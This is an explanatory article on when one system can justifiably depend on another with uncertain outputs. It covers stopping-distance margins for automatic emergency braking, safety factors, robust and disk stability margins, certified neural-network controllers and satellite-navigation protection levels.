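# Bounds and safety margins: when can one system justifiably depend on another whose outputs are uncertain?

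## Dependence, bounds and margins: the basic terms

An uncertain system is one whose output nobody can predict exactly for a given true situation, because of chance, missing knowledge or both. Examples include satellite navigation receivers, distance sensors, neural networks that label images, and language models that write text or take actions on a computer. A dependent system is one that relies on another system's output to work correctly or safely, and that other system may be uncertain. For example, an autopilot follows a satellite position that may be some metres off, and a company's software runs code that a language model wrote.

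It is usually reasonable for one system to depend on another's uncertain output when someone can state how wrong that output may be (a bound) and the dependent system leaves some room for error beyond that (a margin).

In a car's automatic emergency braking system, for example, a sensor estimates the gap to the vehicle ahead, and a controller brakes when the gap becomes too small. Twenty manufacturers now fit such systems to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States, according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a notice from IIHS, an American road-safety institute. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also requires them on all new light vehicles, and its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarifies the standard. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed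 moving the compliance date from September 2029 to September 2031. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that NHTSA's administrator said the technology had progressed less than expected.

### Dependence, trust and failure

The usual vocabulary for dependence comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as anything that interacts with other things, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it, and a user may be another system.

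Dependability has two definitions. The original is the ability to deliver service that "can justifiably be trusted". The trust must be justified, so a system that has merely been lucky so far does not qualify. The alternate definition is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It was added because real systems fail, and engineers need a criterion for when a system that sometimes fails is still dependable. This criterion is especially necessary for systems with uncertain outputs. Someone has to specify the acceptable rate and severity of failure before anyone can check whether a sensor or a model meets them.

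The dependence of system A on system B is the extent to which B's dependability affects A's. It ranges from total dependence, where any failure of B makes A fail, to complete independence. A car that brakes on the reading of a single radar depends on that radar more than a car that also has a camera does. In this vocabulary, trust is accepted dependence. The acceptance may be spelled out in a contract, but it may also be unthinking, or unwilling where A has no alternative. Avižienis and colleagues measure A's trust in B by how few means A has of tolerating B's failures. By that measure, a program that executes whatever code a language model returns trusts the model completely.

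Three further terms describe how a system goes wrong. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never reach the output.

Suppose the radar's software contains a mistake (the fault) that matters only when two vehicles ahead are close together. When they are, the radar stores a gap of 60 m instead of the true 45 m (the error) and sends 60 m to the brake controller (the failure). This failure is an external fault for the controller. It causes the controller to store a decision not to brake (an error), and the car does not slow down (a failure). In this way, a single bad output can pass through a series of connected systems.

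If a radar reads 47 m when the true gap is 45 m, and the supplier promised an accuracy of 3 m, nothing has failed. The bound takes the place of an exact specification. It separates tolerable inaccuracy from failure, so without it nobody can say whether the radar is working.

Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch doubt, in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2020), that this scheme suits automated driving. They argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a car that must interpret an open world. The threat often comes from limited performance rather than a broken part. A neural network that misjudges the distance to an oddly shaped trailer may violate no written requirement. The 2004 definitions partly answer this objection, because they also count it as a failure when the specification does not adequately describe the intended function. But engineers tend to discover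 this inadequacy after an accident. Before then, they have nothing to check the network against, so this part of the objection holds.

### Chance and ignorance

Engineers call uncertainty aleatory when it comes from chance and epistemic when it comes from ignorance. In a report on how weapons laboratories assess nuclear warheads, the US National Academies list manufacturing variation and differences from test to test as aleatory. They list poorly known parameters, missing or incorrect physics in a model, and bugs in its code as epistemic. More knowledge can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, but not aleatory uncertainty.

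Random scatter and constant error need different remedies. Suppose a radar's readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a crooked mounting adds an unmeasured constant error of 2 m. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the scatter to 0.1 m but doesn't change the constant error. Calibrating the radar against a tape measure removes the constant error but not the scatter.

What counts as chance depends partly on the model. Gansch and Adee illustrate this with a universe of two planets. Newton's laws give each planet's exact future position from its starting position and velocity. A table of how often observers found each planet in each region gives only probabilities for the same planets. More observations bring the table closer to the true frequencies, which reduces ignorance but not chance. If a third planet that nobody had thought of disturbs the orbits, both models are wrong.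 Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, or the unknown unknown. They concede that the boundary between it and ordinary ignorance is blurred, and that it can be seen as the extreme case of ignorance.

In *Safe Design*, Hansson (2006) draws a similar distinction using terms from decision theory. "Risk" means that the probabilities are known, as in roulette, and "uncertainty" means that they are not. He argues that engineers almost never face pure risk. Even a well-measured failure rate may not apply in a new setting. One of his examples is that drivers have driven faster or braked later in cars with better brakes, which no laboratory test of the brakes would have shown.

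Ignorance also affects bounds that seem to concern only chance. Hansson points out that data on materials are often too scarce to distinguish between mathematical distributions that give similar probabilities for ordinary values but can give very different ones for extreme values. A bound that can fail only once in a million times depends on the extreme values, where the choice of distribution may be little better than a guess.

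### Bound, limit and margin in the braking example

A bound is a claim, which may be false, that an output, an error or a failure rate lies within a stated range, either always or with a stated probability. An example is "the radar is never wrong by more than 3 m". A limit is an enforced restriction on what a system may output or do, such as a device cutting engine power at 20 m/s. A limit that works also provides a bound, in this case on the speed the engine can produce. A margin is the distance kept between the bounded behaviour and the point where harm or failure begins.

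Take a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Its brakes slow it by 6 m/s every second, after a delay of 0.5 s. The distance it needs to stop is the distance covered during the delay plus the braking distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a) = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m

With a perfect sensor and a perfect model of the brakes, the controller could wait until the gap was 43.3 m before braking, and the car would stop just short of contact. If the estimated gap can be wrong by up to 3 m in either direction, the dangerous error is an overestimate, because it makes the controller brake too late. To be sure that the true gap is at least 43.3 m, the controller must brake at an estimate of 46.3 m. The extra 3 m are not a margin, because an error within the supplier's stated bound could use them all up.

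The calculation also assumes that the brakes perform exactly as modelled, so the designer adds a margin of 5 m. The controller then acts when the estimated gap is 51.3 m, at which point the true gap is at least 48.3 m.

| Quantity | Value | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 43.3 m | The threshold: with a smaller true gap, the car hits |
| Largest error in the estimated gap | 3 m | The bound |
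| Estimate at which the brake must act | 46.3 m | Threshold plus bound |
| Room for an imperfect braking model | 5 m | The margin |
| Estimate at which the brake does act | 51.3 m | Threshold plus bound plus margin |

The 5 m margin is enough if the brakes manage only 5.3 m/s² or the delay is 0.75 s, but not if both happen together. It is also not enough on a wet road where the car slows at 4 m/s². The car then needs 60 m to stop, and in the worst case it hits the other vehicle at nearly 10 m/s. The margin also gives some protection if the bound is false. The car still stops in time if the radar is wrong by 7 m, but not if it is wrong by 10 m.

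If the radar misses the vehicle, no margin helps, because there is no estimate to add it to. De Florio (2016) makes the same point about software in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*. A fault-tolerant program tolerates only the faults its designers listed and is as vulnerable to all others as an ordinary program.

Margins increase false alarms, cases in which the brake acts although the driver would have braked or steered away in time. A 5 m margin makes the brake act a quarter of a second earlier, when some attentive drivers have not yet reacted. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 drivers who approach a stopped vehicle, one reacts in each metre of gap between 60 m and 40 m, and the rest react sooner. If the radar's errors are as often too long as too short, a brake set to act at 46.3 m interrupts three drivers in 100 who needed no help. A brake set to act at 51.3 m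 interrupts eight, three because of the bound and five because of the margin.

Needless hard braking endangers whoever is driving behind and gives drivers a reason to switch the system off. Avižienis and colleagues name safety and availability among the attributes that can conflict, and the designer of a brake has to trade them off when choosing the distance at which it acts. Better knowledge makes this trade-off easier. A radar accurate to 1 m would let the brake act 2 m later with the same margin, and a tested model of the brakes might justify a smaller margin.

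### Factors of safety and the margin-to-uncertainty ratio

Engineers often express the extra room as a multiplier, called a safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. Hansson distinguishes this from a safety margin, which is added rather than multiplied. For airliners, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) normally requires a factor of 1.5 on the limit load. The rotorcraft rules in the eCFR, the code's online edition, define limit loads as the maximum loads expected in service. A limit load is therefore a bound in the sense used above, since nothing enforces it. The small-aeroplane rules in the eCFR require a special factor where a critical design value is uncertain, or where a part is likely to deteriorate or vary in manufacture.

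The choice between a fixed margin and a factor matters. If the car's brakes are 10% weaker than the model assumes, the car needs an extra 3.7 m to stop at 20 m/s, which the 5 m margin covers, and an extra 8.3 m at 30 m/s, which it does not. Multiplying the predicted stopping distance by about 1.12 adds the same 5 m at 20 m/s, but more than 10 m at 30 m/s, where the model predicts 90 m. A factor therefore suits errors that grow with the quantity, while a fixed margin suits constant errors, like that of the crooked mounting.

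According to Hansson, safety factors compensate for five sources of failure: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms and human error. Statistics can at least partly describe loads and materials. The other three are errors in the theory or its use, and a calculation cannot easily correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. However, a safety factor of 1.5 does not tell engineers the probability of failure. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic analysis and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities, while safety factors deal with dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

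Since the 1992 moratorium on nuclear testing, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories have had to vouch for warheads they cannot test. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) describes the older practice at Sandia National Laboratories, where engineers combined conservative requirements, scenarios and assessments and then asserted a margin without quantifying it precisely. The laboratories wanted a more explicit method, and in 2001 they began to use QMU, which compares the margin M with the total uncertainty U.

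In a simple example from the National Academies, a detonator needs 100 V, give or take 5 V, and the firing system supplies 150 V, give or take 10 V. The margin M is 50 V, the uncertainty U is 15 V, and M/U is 3.3. A ratio far above 1 should give high confidence, and one that is not significantly above 1 calls for careful examination. Adding the two uncertainties is valid in this case but may not be when they are statistical. If both were random and independent, the usual rule (the square root of the sum of the squares) would give a U of 11.2 V and a ratio of 4.5.

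Pilch and colleagues warn against relying on the ratio alone, because it doesn't show how someone arrived at U. They want chance and ignorance quantified separately, and judgement and other factors brought into the decision openly. The braking example supports their warning. Their method measures M from the threshold to the design value without first subtracting the bound, so M is 8 m here, not 5 m. If U includes only the radar's 3 m, the ratio is a comfortable 2.7. If the engineer also counts the possibility that the brakes may manage only 5.5 m/s², which adds 3 m to the stopping distance, U doubles and the ratio falls to 1.3, even though the car and the margin are unchanged.

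### Four views and five questions

There are four main views of what justifies depending on an uncertain system: a proof that every behaviour in a stated range is safe, a bound on each output that holds with a stated probability, limits enforced from outside the system, or assurance (evidence and argument) about the uncertain component itself. These views differ on five questions. Is it possible to know the range of uncertainty in advance? Is it possible to show that a failure rate is very low? Does a guard, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe outputs, work regardless of what it guards? Does a bound still hold when engineers connect systems or reuse them elsewhere? Can bounds on language models and agents be tight enough to use?

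## The first view: prove that every behaviour in a stated range is safe

Engineers do not need to know an uncertain system exactly if their design works for everything the system might do. This idea underlies robust control, a branch of control engineering that took shape around 1980. The designer defines an uncertainty set, the collection of possible behaviours that the design must cover, and proves that none of them can cause a failure.

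In the braking example, the 5 m margin is enough for brakes that slow the car at only 5.3 m/s², and stronger brakes stop the car sooner. One calculation therefore covers all brakes from 5.3 m/s² upwards, including brakes that nobody has built or tested. The calculation uses no probabilities, so it does not matter whether the strength of the brakes varies by chance or is unknown. The proof would hold even if an enemy chose the brakes from this range. If the real brakes fall outside the range, the proof does not show that the margin is enough.

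The worst case is easy to find here because weaker brakes always mean a longer stop. It is harder to find when a controller keeps reacting to the results of its own actions. A component can then be dangerous if it is either too strong or too weak.

### Feedback and its classical margins

A feedback controller repeatedly measures the difference between the desired and the actual result and acts to reduce it. Suppose a motor turns an antenna towards a commanded angle. Engineers can describe the whole loop, from the pointing error through the controller and motor to the measured angle, with a formula such as:

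L(s) = k / (s(s + 1)(s + 2))

The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. The factor 1/s appears because the angle accumulates the motor's speed, and the other two factors describe parts that lag by about 1 second and 0.5 seconds. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives a complex number that describes the loop's effect on an oscillation of ω radians per second. Its size is the factor by which the loop amplifies the oscillation, and its angle is the shift in timing.

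Lags make feedback dangerous because a correction that arrives half a cycle (180°) late pushes in the same direction as the swing it should oppose. If the correction is also at least as strong as the original error, the swings never die out.

The motions of the antenna loop follow from the equation s³ + 3s² + 2s + k = 0. The Routh criterion, a standard stability test, shows that they die out only if k is positive and less than 3 × 2 = 6. At k = 6 the antenna swings back and forth forever, once every 4.4 s, and above 6 the swings grow. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain k can rise before it reaches 6. At k = 2, the gain margin is 3, or 9.5 decibels (dB).

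The phase margin is the extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop tolerates when its gain is unchanged. At k = 2, an oscillation of 0.75 rad/s returns at its original size and about 147° late, which leaves a phase margin of about 33°. At this frequency, 33° corresponds to 0.76 s, so a computer that added more delay than that would make the antenna unstable.

*An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes such margins as safety factors for the mismatch between a model and the real system. Flight control typically requires margins of 6 dB in gain and 45° in phase, according to *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025). The antenna loop would meet the gain requirement but not the phase requirement.

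### The small-gain theorem

Real errors are usually more complicated than a uniform change of gain or a fixed delay. For example, a motor may be too strong for slow movements but too weak and late for fast ones. The small-gain theorem covers all such errors at once. It goes back to *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (Zames, 1966), a search for stability conditions that do not require a system to be linear or constant over time.

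Suppose two stable systems, M and Δ, form a loop. Let ‖M‖ and ‖Δ‖ be the largest factors by which M and Δ, respectively, can amplify a signal. By the theorem, the loop is stable if ‖M‖ × ‖Δ‖ < 1.

This holds because every signal shrinks as it goes round the loop. Suppose M multiplies a signal's size by at most 1.5 and Δ by at most 0.6. A disturbance of size 1 then returns with a size of at most 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and after a second trip at most 0.81. The total over all trips is at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the response stays bounded. If the product of the two bounds is 1 or more, the disturbance may never die out.

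To apply the theorem, the engineer takes M to be the known part of the loop and Δ to be the unknown error in the model. Suppose Δ is a relative error, so the real system equals the model multiplied by 1 + Δ. M then amplifies signals by the same factor as the closed-loop response T = L/(1 + L), which describes how strongly the antenna follows an oscillating command. If T peaks at 1.5, the loop tolerates any relative error below 1/1.5 = 0.67.

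For the antenna at k = 2, the peak is 1.84 and the tolerance is 0.54. The gain margin of 3 corresponds to a larger relative error, 2, because it covers only errors that strengthen all signals equally, while the tolerance covers errors with any timing at any frequency.

For linear systems that do not change over time, the limit is exact. If the set includes all errors up to a size larger than 1 divided by the peak, at least one of them makes the loop unstable. The proof in NASA's workshop lecture *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025) shows how to construct such an error, which engineers can then try in a detailed simulation.

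Models are usually less accurate at high frequencies, so engineers let the permitted error grow with frequency. In NASA's example, it is 10% for slow signals and reaches 100% at about 20 rad/s. A controller that responds to signals up to 6 rad/s could withstand errors 3.3 times the permitted size. A faster controller, which responds to signals up to 30 rad/s, has a phase margin of 76°, above the usual 45°, but an error 70% of the permitted size makes it oscillate at 199 rad/s. A good classical margin therefore does not prove that a controller is safe if it works at frequencies where the model is inaccurate.

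### Errors that occur together

Another weakness of classical margins is that each covers only one change at a time. With a gain margin of 3 and a tolerable delay of 0.76 s, the antenna stays stable if the motor is 50% too strong or if the computer adds 0.5 s of delay. Both errors together make it unstable, because 50% more gain reduces the tolerable delay to 0.36 s. Similarly, the braking car's 5 m margin covered weak brakes or a slow reaction, but not both.

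The disk margin repairs this. It multiplies the loop by a complex number f, whose size changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase. In its symmetric form, f ranges over the set

f = (1 + δ/2) / (1 − δ/2), with |δ| < α

where δ is any complex number smaller than α. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop remains stable for every f in the set. Seiler and colleagues prove, with a version of the small-gain theorem, that it equals 1 divided by the peak of |S − T|/2. Here S = 1/(1 + L) is the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance.

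The antenna at k = 2 has a disk margin of 0.51, so it is guaranteed to stay stable if the gain alone changes by a factor between 0.60 and 1.68, or if the phase alone shifts by up to 28°. The guarantee also holds if both change together within the disk, for example with 50% more gain and a 17° shift.

Seiler and colleagues give an extreme example of a loop that has a phase margin of 45° and a gain margin of 2.1, yet can be destabilised by a small joint change in gain and phase. They warn that such loops are a greater concern now that computers design controllers. Engineers who worked with graphs used controllers too simple to have this weakness. An optimisation program with many free parameters can improve both classical margins while making the loop more fragile to joint changes.

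Systems with several loops can hide a similar fragility. A standard example, a simplified spinning satellite, has two control inputs. If f₁ and f₂ are the factors by which the two real gains differ from the model, and both are positive, the satellite is stable only if:

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0

If an engineer varies either f₁ or f₂ and keeps the other at 1, the second term vanishes and the satellite is stable for any positive gain. Each loop therefore seems to have an unlimited gain margin, and its phase margin is 90°. But with f₁ = 0.9 and f₂ = 1.1, the sum is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable.

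The structured singular value, written μ, measures tolerance to such simultaneous errors. The errors δ₁, δ₂ and so on form the diagonal of a matrix Δ, whose other entries are zero because each error affects only its own channel. At each frequency, μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest such Δ that brings the loop to the edge of instability, where det(I − MΔ) = 0. The margin for all loops together is 1 divided by the peak of μ. For the satellite, this analysis guarantees stability only while both gains stay between 0.905 and 1.105. If errors can also occur at the two outputs, the range shrinks to about 5% either way.

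No known algorithm efficiently computes μ exactly in general, but efficient algorithms give upper and lower bounds. The engineer can rely on the margin given by the upper bound.

### Optimal controllers without margins

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. It always has a phase margin of at least 60°, and its loop remains stable if the gain falls to just above half its design value or rises without limit. In the 1970s, this was a reason to think that any controller optimal by a sensible criterion would automatically have good margins.

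But LQR needs an exact measurement of every variable that describes the system's state. Engineers usually have only a few noisy measurements, so they add a Kalman filter, which computes the best estimate of the state from them. The combination, called LQG, is optimal on average if the model is right and the noise has the assumed Gaussian distribution.

In 1978 John Doyle, who worked for the American company Honeywell, asked whether LQG has any guaranteed margins and showed with a two-variable counterexample that it has none. Let m be the ratio of the real gain to the gain in the model, q the weight on deviations and σ the strength of the random disturbances. One condition for stability in his example is:

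1 + (1 − m)df > 0, where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

If q and σ are both 1, df is 17.9, and the loop becomes unstable when the real gain is 5.6% higher than in the model. If both are 10,000, the loop becomes unstable when the gain is just 0.01% too high. Large enough values can make the margin as small as one likes. Doyle added that such examples can also be constructed for systems that are stable without control.

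LQG accounts for random noise optimally but makes no allowance for uncertainty about the model, and the counterexample shows how much that can matter. It meant that designers had to check the margins of each LQG controller individually. In the longer term, it led researchers, including Doyle, to develop methods that put the uncertainty set into the design problem itself, and μ was one of the results.

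Doyle also suggested partly remedying this by designing the filter for fictitious disturbances as well as real ones. In his example, strong fictitious disturbances at the control input restore nearly all of LQR's margins, but the filter is then no longer the best one for the real noise.

### The price of robustness

No controller can be robust at all frequencies and still perform well. Feedback reduces disturbances at frequencies where |S| is below 1 and amplifies them where |S| is above 1. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in the 1940s that these effects obey a kind of conservation law:

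∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

The numbers pᵢ are the unstable poles, whose real parts are the rates at which the uncontrolled system diverges from its intended state. If it does not diverge, the right-hand side is zero, so reducing disturbances at some frequencies requires amplifying them equally at others, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it does diverge, the total amplification must exceed the total reduction. The law applies to every stabilising controller, as long as the loop's response falls off fast enough at high frequencies. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) relates the integral to how much faster or slower the system is with feedback than without it.

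The peak of |S| also measures fragility. The higher it is, the closer the loop comes to returning some oscillation at full size and half a cycle late. The antenna loop illustrates the trade-off:

| Gain k | Gain margin | Phase margin | Tolerable extra delay | Share of a slow disturbance (0.1 rad/s) that remains | Largest amplification of any disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 53° | 2.1 s | 20% | 1.6 times |
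| 2 | 3 | 33° | 0.76 s | 10% | 2.3 times |
| 3 | 2 | 20° | 0.36 s | 7% | 3.5 times |

A higher gain holds the antenna steadier against slow changes in the wind, but it increases the effect of gusts at certain frequencies and leaves a smaller margin for error.

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) explains that real hardware follows its model only up to some frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth. Nearly all the amplification has to fit below that frequency, so a designer can't make it harmless by spreading it thinly over an infinite range, as would be possible in theory.

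He illustrates this with a person balancing a stick. A shorter stick falls faster, and a person can only react to movements of up to perhaps 10 to 15 rad/s. If the limit is 12 rad/s, Bode's law implies that the person must amplify disturbances at least 2.3 times with a 1 m stick and 13 times with a 10 cm stick. Small mistakes can then make the person drop the short stick, and better technique can't change this without a faster reaction.

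Stein applied the same reasoning to the X-29, an experimental aircraft too unstable to fly safely without a computer. Its unstable pole was at 6 rad/s, he put the available bandwidth at 40 rad/s, and the designers wanted good performance up to 3 rad/s. The lowest possible peak of |S| is then about exp((6π + 3)/40) = 1.7. According to Stein, this allowed a phase margin of at most 35°. The military specification required 45°, so the aircraft needed an exemption to fly. Several teams had looked for a better controller and argued over why none of them could find one.

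Grauer, a NASA engineer, rechecked this analysis with detailed models of the X-29. One of them has a phase margin of exactly 35°, and he confirmed that 40 rad/s was a suitable value for the available bandwidth. Stein had attributed this limit to the aircraft's structure and computer, but Grauer found that it came mainly from the actuators and the control law, so it is partly the designer's choice. When he applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft, estimates based on the hardware alone were too optimistic. He concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set exact limits. Bode's law is a theorem, so the method's weakness is its estimate of the bandwidth.

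With perfect measurements, LQR's sensitivity never exceeds 1. This is consistent with the law, which doesn't apply in this form because the response of LQR's loop falls off too slowly at high frequencies. Real sensors and motors make the response fall off faster, so in practice LQR's guarantee holds only approximately.

### Is worst-case design too cautious?

The main objection to worst-case design is that it sacrifices performance to guard against errors that will never occur. The basic small-gain theorem is open to this objection because, as LibreTexts' *Stability Robustness Analysis* notes, it ignores any special structure in the uncertainty set.

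Suppose a system has two uncertain components. Signals from the second reach the first ten times stronger, and signals from the first reach the second ten times weaker, so a full trip round the loop multiplies a signal by 10 × 0.1 = 1, apart from the effect of the errors. If each component has its own independent error, the loop is stable as long as both errors are below 100%. The basic theorem guarantees stability only for errors below 10%, because it also allows for an error that carries signals directly from the first component's input to the second component's output, where the loop amplifies them tenfold. If the components have no such connection, an analysis with μ excludes this error and gives the correct limit of 100%.

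Structure is the best reply to the objection, but it helps only where engineers know something that rules out part of the set. It makes no difference for the satellite. If one gain rises by a fraction ε and the other falls by ε, the stability condition becomes 1 − 101ε² > 0, so ε must be below 0.0995, the same limit that NASA calculates without using structure. The caution is justified here because that dangerous combination of gains is physically possible.

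The objection is still partly right, because a proof for a whole set gives a very unlikely combination of errors the same weight as an everyday one. This is reasonable when a failure would crash an aircraft, but it can be wasteful when a failure would do little harm.

### Proofs for learned controllers

Neural networks often control complicated systems better than classical controllers do, but they are harder to analyse. The main difficulty, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) points out, is that engineers train networks on a finite number of samples, but stability must hold at every point in the region where the system operates.

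Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, made a stability margin a requirement of training. Their network learned by trial and error to steady a flexible rod on a cart using little force. Whenever the researchers could not prove the margin after a training step, they moved the network's parameters to nearby values for which they could. The trained controller had a guaranteed disk margin of 0.353, which implies at least 3 dB of gain margin and 20° of phase margin.

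In simulations with a maximum reward of 4,000, networks without a guarantee scored about 3,000. The guaranteed network scored about 2,250, a quarter less, but still did much better than a linear controller with the same guarantee, which scored about 1,500. The stability margin is well below the 6 dB of gain and 45° of phase usual in flight control. The proof also treats the rod as rigid, so it covers the real rod only if the effect of bending stays within that margin.

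More recent work suggests that much of the caution in such proofs comes from crude mathematics. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, studied a motor that balances a pendulum. The actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25% at any moment. They wanted to prove stability for as large a region of starting angles and speeds as possible.

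An older method replaces each nonlinear part of the system with a simple range that contains it. Its proof must therefore also cover many nonlinear functions that the system does not contain, and it certified a region with an area of 0.80 (in radians times radians per second). A newer method calculates guaranteed bounds on the actual functions, including those of the neural network, and divides the region into smaller boxes where the bounds are too loose. With the same controller, it certified an area of 6.0. Further training of the controller and the proof's key function, on cases where the stability conditions failed, raised this to 8.1.

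Most of the tenfold improvement thus came from a better proof about an unchanged controller. In a second test, with an outside disturbance instead of uncertain torque, the region grew 78-fold, and the better proof alone accounted for a factor of 51. After training in this test, the region proven safe was only slightly smaller than the region in which an automated search found no counterexamples (an area of 12.5, compared with 13.1).

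The better proofs need far more computing time. In the torque test, the older method took about two seconds and the full new procedure took almost two hours, even though the system had only four variables, two for the pendulum and two for the controller's memory. The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables, so a method that works for a pendulum may not be practical for an aircraft.

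## The second view: attach to each output a bound that holds with a stated probability

A range that covers everything a system might do has to be wide enough for its worst performance. Most uncertain systems usually perform much better than that, and they often have information about their current performance. In the second view, the uncertain system therefore publishes a current bound with each output, and each dependent system checks whether the output is good enough for its purpose.

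Suppose the radar in the braking example is accurate to 1 m in clear weather and 8 m in heavy rain. A single fixed bound would have to be 8 m, so with the same 5 m margin the brake would always act at an estimated gap of 56.3 m. If the radar reports its current bound with each reading, the brake can wait until 49.3 m in clear weather and will interrupt fewer drivers who need no help. The radar's designers also do not need to know how each device will use the readings. A cruise control that keeps a long distance might accept a reading accurate to 8 m, while a parking aid would reject even one accurate to 1 m.

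### How an aircraft decides whether to use its position

The most developed example is satellite navigation for aircraft. A GPS receiver calculates its position from measured distances to several satellites. Errors in the satellites' clocks and orbits distort these measurements, as does the ionosphere, a layer of charged gas that delays the signals. The US Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS) measures the distortions at 38 reference stations with precisely known positions. Its master stations calculate corrections and estimate how wrong each may still be, and geostationary satellites broadcast both to aircraft.

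The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* explains what the receiver does with this information. For each satellite, it adds the variances of four errors:

σ² = σ²(clock and orbit) + σ²(ionosphere) + σ²(lower atmosphere) + σ²(receiver)

It then combines the satellites, giving more weight to the better ones and allowing for their directions, since satellites bunched in one part of the sky fix a position poorly. This gives a standard deviation σ_V for the error in height. The vertical protection level is:

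VPL = 5.33 × σ_V

If the errors follow a Gaussian distribution with this standard deviation, the true height lies outside the protection level in about 1 case in 10 million. A similar formula with a factor of 6 gives the horizontal protection level.

Each kind of operation has alert limits, the largest errors it can tolerate. The aircraft may use the position for an operation only while the protection levels are below that operation's alert limits.

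| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | None |
| Approach with vertical guidance down to 250 feet | 40 m | 50 m |
| Approach with vertical guidance down to 200 feet | 40 m | 35 m |

If σ_V is 5 m, the vertical protection level is 26.7 m and the aircraft may follow the guidance down to 200 feet. If σ_V is 8 m, the level is 42.6 m and the guidance is usable only down to 250 feet. If σ_V is 10 m, the level is 53.3 m and the pilot cannot use the vertical guidance. The actual error might be 1 m in all three cases, but nobody on board knows it, so the decision depends on how large the error could be.

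Aviation calls this kind of trustworthiness integrity. It includes the bound and a maximum time for warning the user when the bound no longer holds, which is six seconds for WAAS. The probability of a dangerous error without a warning must stay below 1 in 10 million per approach, and an approach counts as 150 seconds. WAAS assigns 98% of this risk to vertical errors and 2% to horizontal ones, which gives the factors of 5.33 (vertical) and 6 (horizontal). Trilles, Maliet and colleagues give the international standard as 2 in 10 million in *Overview of Overbounding Techniques for Integrity Purposes*. The difference matters little, since doubling the permitted risk would lower the vertical factor only to about 5.2.

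The bounds also expire. WAAS updates its bounds on satellite errors every six seconds. During an approach with vertical guidance, the receiver must stop using a bound after 12 seconds, so if the radio link fails, the aircraft loses the service instead of continuing with an old bound.

No bound of this kind covers every conceivable error. Engineers write threat models that list the conditions WAAS must protect against, including their size and likelihood. One covers faults in a satellite's clock or broadcast orbit. The SBAS chapter describes five such GPS faults after 2008, the worst of which produced an orbit error of more than 400 m. When these faults happened in view of WAAS, it corrected the smaller errors and warned users about those too large to correct. Deliberately false signals are a different threat. Lawrence (2026), in *FAA Navigation Programs Update*, calls jamming and false signals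 a risk to aviation and lists methods for authenticating GPS and WAAS signals as work in progress at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Overbounding

Real errors do not exactly follow a Gaussian distribution, especially in the tails, where the rare large errors are. The master station therefore broadcasts a standard deviation larger than the one it observes. The question is how much larger it needs to be.

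The receiver adds errors from several satellites, so it is not enough to choose, for each satellite, a Gaussian distribution that exceeds the required bound at least as often as the real errors do. Suppose two satellites have independent errors, each either +2.5 m or −2.5 m with equal probability. A Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 m exceeds 2.58 m in 1% of cases, and the real errors never do, so the Gaussian looks cautious for each satellite. For the sum of the two errors, it gives a 99% bound of about 3.6 m (2.58 × √2). But the real errors have the same sign half the time, and their sum is then 5 m in either direction.

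Overbounding demands more. A distribution O overbounds the real error X if O has at least as much probability as X beyond every distance from zero, on both sides:

P(O > x) ≥ P(X > x) and P(O < −x) ≥ P(X < −x), for every x > 0

The Gaussian in the example fails this test at 2 m, for instance, because the real errors always exceed 2 m but fewer than 5% of the Gaussian errors do.

Trilles and colleagues prove that overbounds for individual errors combine into an overbound for their sum if the errors are independent, symmetric around zero and more likely to be small than large. Under these conditions, replacing one error with a more spread-out one always makes the sum more spread out. Multiplying an error by a constant also preserves the overbound. The receiver only multiplies and adds, so a valid overbound for each satellite gives a valid overbound for the position.

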